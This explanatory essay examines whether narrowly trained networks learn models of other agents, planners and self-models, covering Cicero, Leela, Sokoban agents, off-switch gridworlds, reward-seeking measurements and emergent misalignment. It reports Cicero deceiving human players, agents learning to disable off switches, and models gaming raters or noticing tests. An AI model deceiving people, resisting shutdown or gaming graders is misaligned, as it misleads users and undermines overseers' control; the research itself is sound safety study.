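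Chess moves usually contain no information about a player's job or opinion of AI, or about the plans of a network's developers, so even a larger network couldn't learn these things from them. Chess also offers little reward for modeling what players believe, because both players can see the whole board, unlike in poker, where each player's cards are hidden from the others.

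## Poker and Diplomacy: games that reward modeling other minds

In poker, unlike chess, players can't see the whole position. In Texas Hold'em, each player has two private cards and combines them with up to five cards that everyone can see. The value of a bet depends on cards the player can't see, and the main evidence about those cards is how the other players behave.

Interpreting that evidence requires a model of the player who produced it. Suppose a player has a strong hand a quarter of the time and always bets big with it. If the player also bluffs with one in three weak hands, a big bet means a strong hand half the time. If the player bluffs with only one in nine, it means a strong hand three-quarters of the time.

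Yet a program can play superb poker without studying people. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain programs that learn by playing against themselves converge on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In 2017 a program called Libratus beat top professionals at two-player poker. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Noam Brown, who led the team behind Libratus, as saying that at the end of each day the team gave the professionals a log of every hand the program had held. The professionals lost even with these logs. A good enough mixture of strong hands and bluffs works even against people who have seen many examples of it.

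This approach fails when players need allies, because a program that has only cooperated with copies of itself may learn conventions that people don't share. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes an earlier program, DORA, that learned the strategy game Diplomacy without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version but played poorly with anyone but itself in the full seven-player game. Unlike hidden cards, which reward modeling what an opponent might hold, alliances with people reward modeling how people in particular behave.

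### A network trained on poker hands

In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) looked for representations of hidden information in a transformer trained on poker. They lacked a large set of complete records from real games, so they generated more than two million six-player hands with scripted players. The script estimated a player's chance of winning by simulation, then chose an action according to the player's style, including how often they bluffed and how readily they raised. The transformer, which had 87 million weights, learned to fill in missing pieces of these records. The paper describes this training as both pretraining and fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the transformer started from random weights, as a narrow-domain model would.

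A nonlinear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, with about 98% accuracy, and a linear probe with about 80%. The rank can be worked out from the cards in the record, much as the Othello board can be worked out from the moves. Kamel and colleagues then removed everyone's private cards except the first player's and trained a probe to estimate that player's chance of winning. Its estimates correlated with the simulated chances at 0.59, accounting for about 35% of their variation.

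The chance of winning depends on the opponents' hidden cards, but a network can estimate it fairly well without inferring anything about those cards. For example, a pair of aces is good against almost any hand. The result therefore doesn't show that the network used the betting to work out what the opponents held.

In theory, it should. If *h* stands for the hidden cards, the best prediction of the next action is

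P(action | history) = Σ P(action | *h*, history) × P(*h* | history),

where the sum runs over every possible *h*. A network that kept track of the second factor would have a belief about what the other players hold. But Kamel and colleagues report no probes for opponents' cards or playing styles, no interventions, and no comparison with an untrained network. Their script also gave every player a new random style for each hand, so the network had only a few actions from which to infer it. Keeping the same players for hundreds of hands would make their styles much more worth modeling, and the researchers would know the true settings to probe for.

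### How Cicero predicts, plans and talks

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets and compete for control of Europe before the First World War. Whoever captures 18 of the 34 regions called supply centers wins. Before each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, and then they all submit their orders simultaneously. Forces of equal strength block each other, so players can rarely advance without help, but nothing obliges anyone to keep an agreement. Meta's *CICERO* (2022), which announced a system that plays Diplomacy with people in ordinary English, describes Diplomacy as "a game about people rather than pieces".

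Cicero, the program described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), starts with a model trained to imitate human players. The model predicts everyone's orders from the board and the conversation so far. A program that only imitates is easy to mislead. In Meta's example, an opponent writes that they are glad Cicero agreed to leave Paris. People in the training games wrote such things only after a real agreement, so a pure imitator might leave Paris even if it had never agreed to.

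Cicero therefore adjusts each prediction to account for what would benefit the player. If the other players' behavior is held fixed, the adjusted probability of an action *a* is proportional to

τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ),

where τ(*a*) is the probability from the imitation model, *Q*(*a*) is the action's expected value to the player, and λ sets how closely the prediction stays to imitation. Suppose the imitation model gives an ally an 80% chance of keeping a promise and a 20% chance of attacking, and attacking is worth 0.1 more. With λ at 1, the predicted chance of an attack is 22%. With λ at 0.1 it rises to 40%, and at 0.05 to 65%. Each player's best move depends on the others', so Cicero repeats the calculation for all of them and averages the results.

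Cicero also predicts a player's orders using the conversation it has had with that player, so when it plans a joint attack with an ally, it doesn't assume that the victim knows about the plan. These predictions are agent models in the sense used here, because they represent other players' intentions and, in a limited way, their beliefs.

Cicero then chooses the orders with the highest expected value against the predicted moves, with a small bonus for orders that fit its conversations and human habits. A value function learned through self-play estimates how good the resulting position would be. This is planning, although Cicero accounts for the effects of its dialogue only on the current turn and doesn't model how a broken promise might damage a relationship later.

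Cicero's language model bases each message on an "intent", which consists mainly of the orders Cicero currently plans to give and the orders it will try to get from the recipient. Cicero chooses the recipient's orders by finding which of the recipient's plausible moves would help Cicero most. The language model writes several candidate messages, and filters discard those that are nonsensical or contradict the plan. Another filter predicts how all the players would act after each message and rejects messages that would lower the expected value of Cicero's planned move. Cicero thus represents people as agents whose behavior its messages can change, which the chess experiments did not require.

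In one test position, Cicero was playing France and had offered England a truce. When England accepted, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that the English fleet would withdraw, and it withdrew its own. When England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance of an attack and kept its defenses in place.

Cicero's engineers built a planner with a separate prediction for each player because they judged that the game required one, whereas Othello-GPT developed its board model without being designed to. Cicero is good evidence about what it takes to play Diplomacy with people, but weaker evidence about what a network would learn if nobody designed it to model them.

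### Results against people

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The organizers didn't tell players that they were facing an AI, and only one person later mentioned suspecting that an account might be a bot.

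The wins alone don't show how much Cicero's conversation contributed. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 more games, in which people were told that a bot was playing. Cicero won 20 of them, but only 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people to change their moves succeeded, compared with 21.1% of people's attempts to persuade each other. The researchers also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero in which some copies could send messages. The most useful kind of message added about 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages from old games, too little to distinguish from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

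Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying". These results weaken the claim that Cicero won by understanding people through conversation. They are weaker evidence about its predictions of people's moves, because every copy kept its planner even when it couldn't communicate. Messages may also matter less between copies of the same program than between Cicero and people.

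### The dispute over its honesty

Meta's researchers described Cicero's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful". They had tied its messages to its planned moves and tried to keep lies out of the data used to teach it what messages meant. They scored each turn in the human games by how likely it was to be followed by a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", then removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). Mike Lewis, a member of the team, wrote that Cicero would never intentionally backstab an ally but sometimes changed its mind.

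In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the game transcripts and disagreed. In one game, Cicero, playing France, arranged with Germany to move against England. It then promised to help defend England, and afterward told Germany that it was ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because the plan with Germany came before the promise. In another game, Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

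The disagreement depends partly on what the honesty rule covered. Cicero recalculates its intent every time it sends or receives a message. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a LessWrong post, points out that each message could therefore have matched the plan when Cicero sent it, even if the sequence misled England completely. The post calls this a poor defense, because a commitment that may disappear with the next message is hardly a commitment. The transcripts can't show Cicero's intent at each point, but a log of its intents could.

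Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, describes a different way it misled people. When Cicero was about to attack someone, its candidate messages revealed the attack, so the filter for strategic value rejected them all and Cicero went silent. On the next turn it often apologized for not seeing the player's message in time, and people usually forgave it. Zijlstra thinks it picked up the excuse from human players, who often use it after a silence.

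The intents contained only moves in the game, so linking messages to plans did nothing to prevent untrue statements about the past or about Cicero itself, such as the false excuse and the invented girlfriend. Neither is good evidence that the planner devised a lie, because the language model could have produced both by imitating what people say. Cicero's silence before attacks was more systematic, because the engineers had added the filter to stop it from revealing harmful information.

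Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) likewise classifies Cicero by the beliefs it caused, despite its designers' efforts to make it honest. By that standard Cicero deceived people, but it may have broken fewer promises than they did. Wongkamjan and colleagues' software flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and in 1.5% of people's messages to each other. However, only about half of the flags were correct, and the software couldn't detect a betrayal of a general alliance. People thought Cicero lied about twice as often as other people did, perhaps partly because they knew a bot was playing.

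Meta did not contest the criticism when the press reported it, saying in a statement carried by the Taipei Times (2024) that the models were "trained solely to play the game Diplomacy".

### What Cicero learned from elsewhere

That description omits Cicero's language pretraining. Its 2.7-billion-weight dialogue model learned from general internet text before its engineers trained it on 40,408 Diplomacy games with messages. The model that predicted moves from conversations also started from a pretrained language model. Cicero therefore didn't learn its skill with people from the game alone, and it isn't a narrow-domain model. We can't tell from its games whether a network that began with random weights would have learned as much about people from Diplomacy records.

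Diplodocus, which Meta built for the version of Diplomacy without messages, comes closer to testing this. It used human games to keep its play compatible with people's. Zijlstra recalls a game as Austria in which Diplodocus, playing Italy, entered Austrian territory early. It then built fleets and repeatedly gave Zijlstra's units support they didn't need, which looked like an offer of friendship. Zijlstra started to cooperate and left an opening, and Diplodocus attacked at once. This is one player's interpretation of one game, and the program may have chosen each move for its immediate value without planning the whole deception. Still, its moves influenced an expert's expectations without language.

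Agents can negotiate without everyday language. The agents in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* bargain over Diplomacy moves through a formal protocol of binding contracts, and the researchers used them to study when agents might misrepresent their plans. Such a system could use a few kinds of symbol to learn about promises and betrayal, but it would not learn how people talk about them.

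### Narrow domains that involve people

A domain's narrowness doesn't determine how much it involves people. Diplomacy has 75 regions, two types of unit and a short list of legal orders, yet a good player has to predict whom others trust and what they intend. Predicting how proteins fold is also a narrow task, but nobody's intentions affect the answer. A system that recruits patients for drug trials would also have a narrow task, but its success would depend on what patients fear and what doctors tell them. Restricting a system to one domain therefore doesn't guarantee that it won't model agents. Developers also need to ask whether people produced the data and whether people will respond to what the system does.

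Cicero still modeled people in order to score well in a board game. Its planner could choose only orders for its own units and moves to propose to other players, and it valued these by their effect on its score. Capturing supply centers gives a player power over others, but only within the game. Nothing the planner used represented Meta, the computers Cicero ran on, or what would happen if someone switched it off. The language model had probably learned something about these things from the internet, but the planner had no way to query it about them.

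Newer systems often lack this separation. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any large language model play the full game without Cicero's specialized parts. *Contrastive representation learning for self-supervised deception detection in edge LLMs* reports that in the hidden-role game Among Us, models trained with reinforcement learning are better at producing deception than at detecting it. These results are weak evidence about the effects of narrow training, because a general language model has already learned about people from other text. But they make Cicero's limits less reassuring as a guide to later systems, since the network that chooses the moves may also have learned about AI companies and off switches.

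## Leela Chess Zero and Sokoban: planning without a self-model

Cicero can plan because its engineers built a planner into it. The worry about narrow training is that a network might also learn to plan internally without being designed to. The best evidence that this happens comes from the chess program Leela Chess Zero and from networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

Leela is a chess engine modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its neural network gives each legal move a probability, and a conventional search program uses these probabilities to look ahead at how the game might continue. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search to find out whether the network also looks ahead on its own, in a single pass through its 15 layers. Even without the search, the network has a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

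The network learned from games in which an earlier version of Leela chose its moves by search. If the search spent a share π(*a*) of its visits on move *a*, and the network gives that move a probability *q*(*a*), the loss for the position is

−Σ π(*a*) log *q*(*a*),

which is lowest when *q* equals π. The search visits a move more often when the positions that follow it look good, so π depends on what could happen several moves later. Training therefore rewards a network that can anticipate those moves. Random Othello games offered no such reward.

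### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best line of play. They discarded puzzles that the full Leela network got wrong and puzzles that a smaller version could solve, since the latter might not require looking ahead. This left about 22,500. In one of them, White gives up a knight by moving it to g6, which makes sense only if White has foreseen the checkmate that follows. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

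The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could use an intervention called activation patching. They altered one piece in a puzzle so that the network preferred a different move. Then they ran the network on the original puzzle, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered version. If the network became less confident in the correct move, the replaced activations must have carried information it needed. They chose alterations that hardly affected the smaller network, so the test would detect what the stronger network does differently.

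In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. As expected, the altered square and the first move's landing square also had large effects at some layers. The most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

An attention head in layer 12 carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set the single attention weight that links these squares to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

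Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the future move. Each follows the moves of one type of piece, such as a rook. The researchers took the heads for the piece that would make the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of that move's landing square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

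They also trained a probe on the network's activations before any piece had moved. Given the landing square of the best first move, the probe had to find the landing square of the third, two turns ahead. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues tested hard puzzles that the network solves, and they do not claim that it looks ahead in every position.

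Planning involves evaluating what different actions would lead to, as well as following a single line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles in which the network divided its probability about evenly between two good first moves. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, so what it represents about later moves affects its choice between the two. Cruz also found signs that the network represents its own moves further ahead, up to the seventh move of a line, counting both players' moves. The probe for the seventh move was weak, though, and this seems close to the network's limit.

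Cruz could not determine whether the network plans or relies on sophisticated pattern matching. The network could have learned, for example, that a certain kind of knight sacrifice usually comes before a rook check. But I find it hard to explain by stored patterns alone why its choice depends so much on information about rook moves from a square the rook has not reached. The network appears to plan a few moves ahead in sharp positions, though researchers have only partly described how.

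### Finding a solution and then dropping it

A network that contains a planner doesn't always act on its plans. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) showed this for the same network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They applied the network's output stage to the activations of earlier layers, which shows what move it would choose if it stopped there. In some puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but below another move by the final layer. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate.

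The look-ahead still worked in these positions. Patching the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect, as before, and a probe could identify that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The failure arose in the last layers, where the network increasingly favors moves that protect its king and reduce the opponent's threats. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. In 97% of the puzzles, a separate output of the network, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the correct move above the one after the move the network chose.

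To test whether the preference for safety was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues found a direction in the activations that makes the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, and shifted the activations in the opposite direction in a late layer. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the size of the shift. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

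Some of this improvement may come from bolder play. Puzzles tend to reward bold moves, so a network that plays more of them would solve more puzzles whether or not an earlier layer had found the answers. With the same push, the network also solved 34% of the general puzzles for which no layer had found the answer, so the push does more than recover solutions that the network had dropped. The evidence that the network had already found the solutions comes mainly from the middle layers and the look-ahead tests.

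Training would have pushed the network toward the solutions to the forgotten puzzles if it had included these positions. The network learned to match the results of search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles, the search spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The network probably makes these mistakes because it learned to play safely in ordinary positions, where that usually works, and does the same in rare positions where it doesn't.

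A newer Leela network shows something similar. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) examines a position in which White can give checkmate in one move. The network gave the mating move a probability of only 29%, below the 36% it gave a pawn capture. The researchers traced the low probability to features that overemphasized defense. This result covers a single position, but the researchers reached it with a different method.

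Like the taxi network, Leela's network could do more than its output suggested. But someone who knew only that it looks ahead would have predicted the wrong moves in these puzzles. A planning ability that other habits usually override could also start to determine behavior when conditions change, as it did when the researchers changed the network's activations.

### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

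In Sokoban, an agent walks around a small grid with walls and pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks researchers have studied most use a 2019 design called DRC, which has a memory laid out like the grid. Before every step, the network runs through its three layers three times.

These networks learn by model-free reinforcement learning, which means the designers don't include a part that predicts how an action will change the grid. If a network plans, it must have learned to predict this itself.

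Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained linear probes on the network's memory to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar probes that received only the picture of the grid. Together, the memory probes' predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

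The researchers could watch these routes develop during the first few steps, growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. Several routes often developed at once. In one puzzle, the network first represented a short route through a corridor. Pushing the box that way would have blocked the agent's access to another box and target, and after a few more rounds of computation the network switched to a longer route. In other puzzles, it first assigned two boxes to the same target and then sent one of them elsewhere. When the researchers added a wall across a route the network had already formed, the network formed a new one around it.

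To test whether the plans guide the agent, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers edited its memory to mark the short route as one it would never use and to point it toward the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of the first set and pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81% of the second. Random edits of similar size succeeded 4% to 34% of the time.

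Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network's plans reach much further ahead than Leela's. On hard puzzles, a probe predicted the direction of box pushes with over 90% accuracy about 50 steps in advance. Changing a planned push in the network's memory changed the actual push in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried every other direction and counted a success if any worked. Edits that would have left a box stuck against a wall often failed.

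The researchers also noticed that the agent often walks in circles at the start of a puzzle, although each step reduces its reward. The circles seem to give it time to finish its plan. Its plans improved faster while it was circling than at other times, and making it wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still, these agents replaced many of their circles with waiting.

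### How the network builds a plan

The 2024 study found no sign that the network generates several complete plans, gives each a value and picks the best, although the researchers had low confidence in this conclusion. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the same network's weights and worked out much of its method.

The network's memory contains many grid-shaped layers of numbers, called channels. In some of them, a high value on a square means a box there will be pushed in a particular direction, such as down. Small patterns of weights, which the network applies at every square, extend a box's route from one square to the next, so they must encode where a push in each direction takes a box. The network has therefore learned part of a model of how the game works, even though its designers did not provide one.

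Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights pass these values back along a route that leads to a dead end, which erases the route and leaves room for another. When two routes lead away from the same box, they suppress each other until the stronger one wins. This process makes parts of plans compete but does not compare complete plans. When the researchers erased what the channels for routes had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 58 percentage points, compared with about 11 when they did the same to the other channels. They also trained four more networks from different starting weights, and these worked in a similar way.

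Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is an agentic mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Its goal differs slightly from the training reward. The reward penalizes every step, but the network's values along a route don't reflect the route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because it connects a box to a target first. By exploiting this, the researchers got the agent to take the longer of two routes. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that a learned planner can do well in training while evaluating its options by a standard other than the reward.

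DRC's grid-shaped memory suits Sokoban well, so planning may not emerge as easily elsewhere. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment, but they did find evidence of planning in a network without DRC's recurrent memory and in a simple version of Pac-Man. Training on a narrow task can therefore produce a planner that nobody designed, at least when planning helps the network score well.

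### Why these planners don't need a self-model

These results show less about the danger of narrow training if the planners have no self-model. The Sokoban agent can plan 50 steps ahead, but its plans are about boxes, not about what would happen if its developers retrained it or turned it off. I think this is right about Leela and the Sokoban networks, although some of what they represent can look like a self-model.

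The Sokoban network has channels that mark where the agent is, alongside others for boxes and targets. The agent's position is part of the puzzle, like a wall's position, and tracking it doesn't require representing the network that controls the agent. Leela's designers encode the pieces as belonging to the player or the opponent. That doesn't require a self-model either, and neither do the "mine" and "yours" that Othello-GPT learned by itself.

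Predicting its own moves brings the network closer to a self-model, because it then represents something true about its future behavior. But the prediction is still a route through the grid. When Bush and colleagues gave their network puzzles that contained no agent, it still formed plans that connected boxes to targets, though it sometimes dropped them later. Its planning evidently doesn't depend on representing an agent who will carry out the plan.

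The Sokoban network may walk in circles because training taught it to avoid pushing boxes while its plan is incomplete. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the network knows it needs time to think. Its behavior would then depend on its own internal state, but it wouldn't have to represent that state as belonging to a machine that runs at a certain speed.

Leela trains by playing against itself, but that doesn't require it to represent copies of itself either. The network's input is a position, which doesn't identify the opponent. And because every opponent in training is a copy, representing that fact wouldn't help the network distinguish one situation from another. The network can learn how its opponents play without learning that they are copies.

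None of these experiments probed for a representation of training or shutdown, so the case against a self-model rests on what training rewards. In Taufeeque and colleagues' version of Sokoban, the total reward for a puzzle is

*R* = 10*S* + *B* − 0.1*T*,

where *S* is 1 if the agent solves the puzzle and 0 otherwise, *B* is the number of times it pushes a box onto a target minus the number of times it pushes one off, and *T* is the number of steps. Everything in this formula is a fact about the grid. Let *Z* be a fact about the computer or the developers, such as whether they will switch the network off next week. Then

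E[*R* | grid, actions, *Z*] = E[*R* | grid, actions].

The best actions are the same whatever *Z* is, so knowing *Z* can't raise the score. Leela's loss is similar, since the search calculates the loss target from the board position.

Researchers have generalized this argument using causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what in an agent's situation. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, explains that an observation makes no difference to an agent's best possible performance if it is independent of the agent's utility, the score the agent is trying to raise. Controlling a variable is also useless if the variable can't affect that score. In terms of the diagram, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) states that an agent can never gain from changing a variable if no chain of causes leads from that variable to the agent's utility.

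Training doesn't penalize an agent for being switched off, even though an agent that isn't running can't earn rewards, because it adjusts the weights using only the games that take place. If developers stop a run on Tuesday, the games they would have played on Wednesday don't count as losses, and training doesn't discourage any action in Tuesday's games for leading to the shutdown. By-products like those in the grid-walk networks are unlikely to include knowledge of shutdown, since a Sokoban puzzle contains no information about the developers' plans.

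### When shutdown or hardware affects the score

A different training setup could reward knowledge about the system itself. Whether it does depends on what affects the score, whatever the designers intended. *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that a causal diagram that omits a real link to the agent's utility can miss an incentive to control something. For example, if a crash on the training computer counted as a lost game and the agent could influence how often crashes occurred, training would reward it for preventing them.

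Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a small example with an off switch. An agent has to walk down a corridor to a goal worth 50 points, and each step costs one point. On the way, it must cross a square that stops it half the time, leaving it stuck until the 100 steps are over. A button disables this mechanism but lies off the shortest path. Ignoring the cost of the walk itself, an agent that skips the button can expect

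½ × 50 + ½ × (−100) = −25 points,

while one that presses it gets 50 points minus a short detour. The highest-scoring behavior is therefore to disable the off switch. The researchers would prefer an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, but the reward doesn't reflect this.

An agent can learn to press the button without a self-model, since it only has to discover that stepping on a certain square leads to higher scores. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) makes the same point about robots with an emergency stop button. A robot that is unaware of the stop button may still find that its trials last longer and earn more reward when it locks a door or disables its human operator. In the version of the off-switch game in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), the agent's only input is a number that encodes its position and whether the button has been pressed. The agent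 could learn to avoid shutdown using a table with one entry for each number. Avoiding shutdown is therefore poor evidence of a self-model, and a system without one won't necessarily let people turn it off.

Training can also reward an agent for anticipating changes to itself. The same 2021 study includes a game in which an agent can drink whisky, which makes some of its later moves random. If those moves lower its score, the agent does better by taking this effect into account. But here too, the agent may need only a rule about the whisky square.

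Such rules become less useful as situations vary. Suppose developers train an agent on thousands of long computing jobs that run on the same machines as the agent. In some jobs the agent runs out of memory, in others an operator pauses it, and in others an update changes how it behaves halfway through. If each of these affects the score and the agent sees signs of them in advance, it could learn a separate rule for each. But a single representation of what the agent runs on, who can change it and what happens when they do would also work in new cases. Varied training had a similar effect on the Othello and taxi networks.

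A representation like that would be a self-model in the full sense. An agent that also planned with it could compare the outcome of letting an operator pause it with the outcome of preventing the pause. The task could still be narrow, provided that the system's own operation affects the score in ways it can predict or influence. The machine that plays chess or Sokoban is not part of the game, but an agent that manages the computers it runs on is part of its own task.

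## Language models: when narrow training starts from broad data

A language model begins training with the same task as Othello-GPT, predicting the next token. But it learns from books, websites and code, which describe people, governments, companies, computers and AI systems. Its training text also includes research papers on how developers train and test language models.

Predicting text therefore makes a much wider range of knowledge useful. Facts about AI training, which are useless for predicting chess moves, help predict the next word in an article about a chatbot company. A large network trained on enough such articles can predict them better by representing how companies train models, what graders check and what happens when engineers shut a system down.

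This first stage of training, called pretraining, still does little to reward a self-model. People wrote most of the documents before the network read them, and the next word of an article about a server shutdown is the same whichever network is predicting it. The network needs to represent AI systems as part of the world, but it doesn't need to represent that it is one of them. Later stages can reward it for doing so, because its own outputs then determine its score.

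### Cotra's argument

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, made an influential case in 2022 that training would reward a model for understanding its own situation. Her essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, imagines a company that trains one model to do many kinds of work on a computer and rewards it based on people's ratings. The raters sometimes make mistakes or prefer a flattering answer to a true one, so a model that understands how they think, and how the company turns their ratings into reward, can score higher than one that does the work honestly. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

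Suppose the raters reward the wrong answer on 5% of questions. A model that has learned everything about the task and always gives the right answer then gets 95% of the possible reward. During training, it can still gain the remaining 5% by learning to predict the raters' errors too.

The argument applies only if the model has information about its situation and that situation affects its score, and the games met neither condition. Even then, the argument is about what would score best, and training may produce something else. A model might gain the last five points through habits such as sounding confident, without representing raters at all, much as the orbit networks predicted planetary motion without representing gravity. Such habits work less well as tasks grow more varied, and Cotra's imagined company trains its model on a very wide range of tasks.

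### How aware current models are

OpenAI reports on its alignment research blog that models appear to become more situationally aware as they become more capable. It adds that some models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests, which measure whether models behave as their developers intend.

Most available measurements cover one part of situational awareness, whether a model represents the process that scores it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several of them. Anthropic searched the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 for signs that the model was representing a grader and found them in about 5% of a sample of training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. On tests designed to bring out reasoning about graders, two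 checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OpenAI's o3 wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42%, so written reasoning alone would miss some cases.

Anthropic's results on Claude Fable 5 come closest to the evidence from Othello. Linear probes showed that the model represents training environments differently depending on whether they are easy or harder to cheat in, and the difference grew during training. When the researchers steered the activations against the model's representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. Researchers can therefore read the representation and the model uses it, as with Othello-GPT's board, but it represents part of the model's own training.

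These figures don't measure self-modeling, because a model could recognize a graded task from a familiar cue, such as a leftover test file, without representing that the grade will change its weights. The 5% and the 30% also come from different models in different situations, so they don't show a trend.

### Fine-tuning starts from a broad model

Developers often adapt a pretrained model to one job by fine-tuning it on examples of that job. People call this narrow training, although only the new examples are narrow. The model keeps most of what it learned before, as Cicero's pretrained dialogue model did, but the fine-tuning leaves a detectable mark. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations, which researchers can use to work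 out the subject.

The difference matters most for a finding called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterward, the model also gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code, on subjects such as power and harm. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes this from an ordinary jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to comply with harmful requests. An emergently misaligned model can still refuse direct requests for harm while giving worse answers to open-ended questions.

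OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and showed that it isn't specific to code. Its researchers fine-tuned models on wrong advice in several fields. Some of the advice was obviously wrong, such as telling a person never to see a doctor, and some was subtly wrong. Every set of wrong advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code did, although the researchers attribute this to how they generated the advice. The subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than the obvious ones.

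The leading explanation is that pretraining leaves the model with features for many kinds of character, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the features for bad characters. Suppose a malicious author leaves a security flaw in 80% of programs and a well-meaning one in 10%. Each flawed program multiplies the odds that the author is malicious by eight, so four in a row make malice more likely than not, even if the starting odds were 1,000 to one against it. Fine-tuning changes weights and need not follow this calculation, but the example shows how narrow data can be strong evidence about an author's general character. Once fine-tuning has strengthened the features for a malicious author, the model's answers on every subject should change.

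Interventions support this explanation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning four openly available models on misaligned data strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Amplifying a single feature made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time, and steering could also return misaligned models to nearly their original behavior. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

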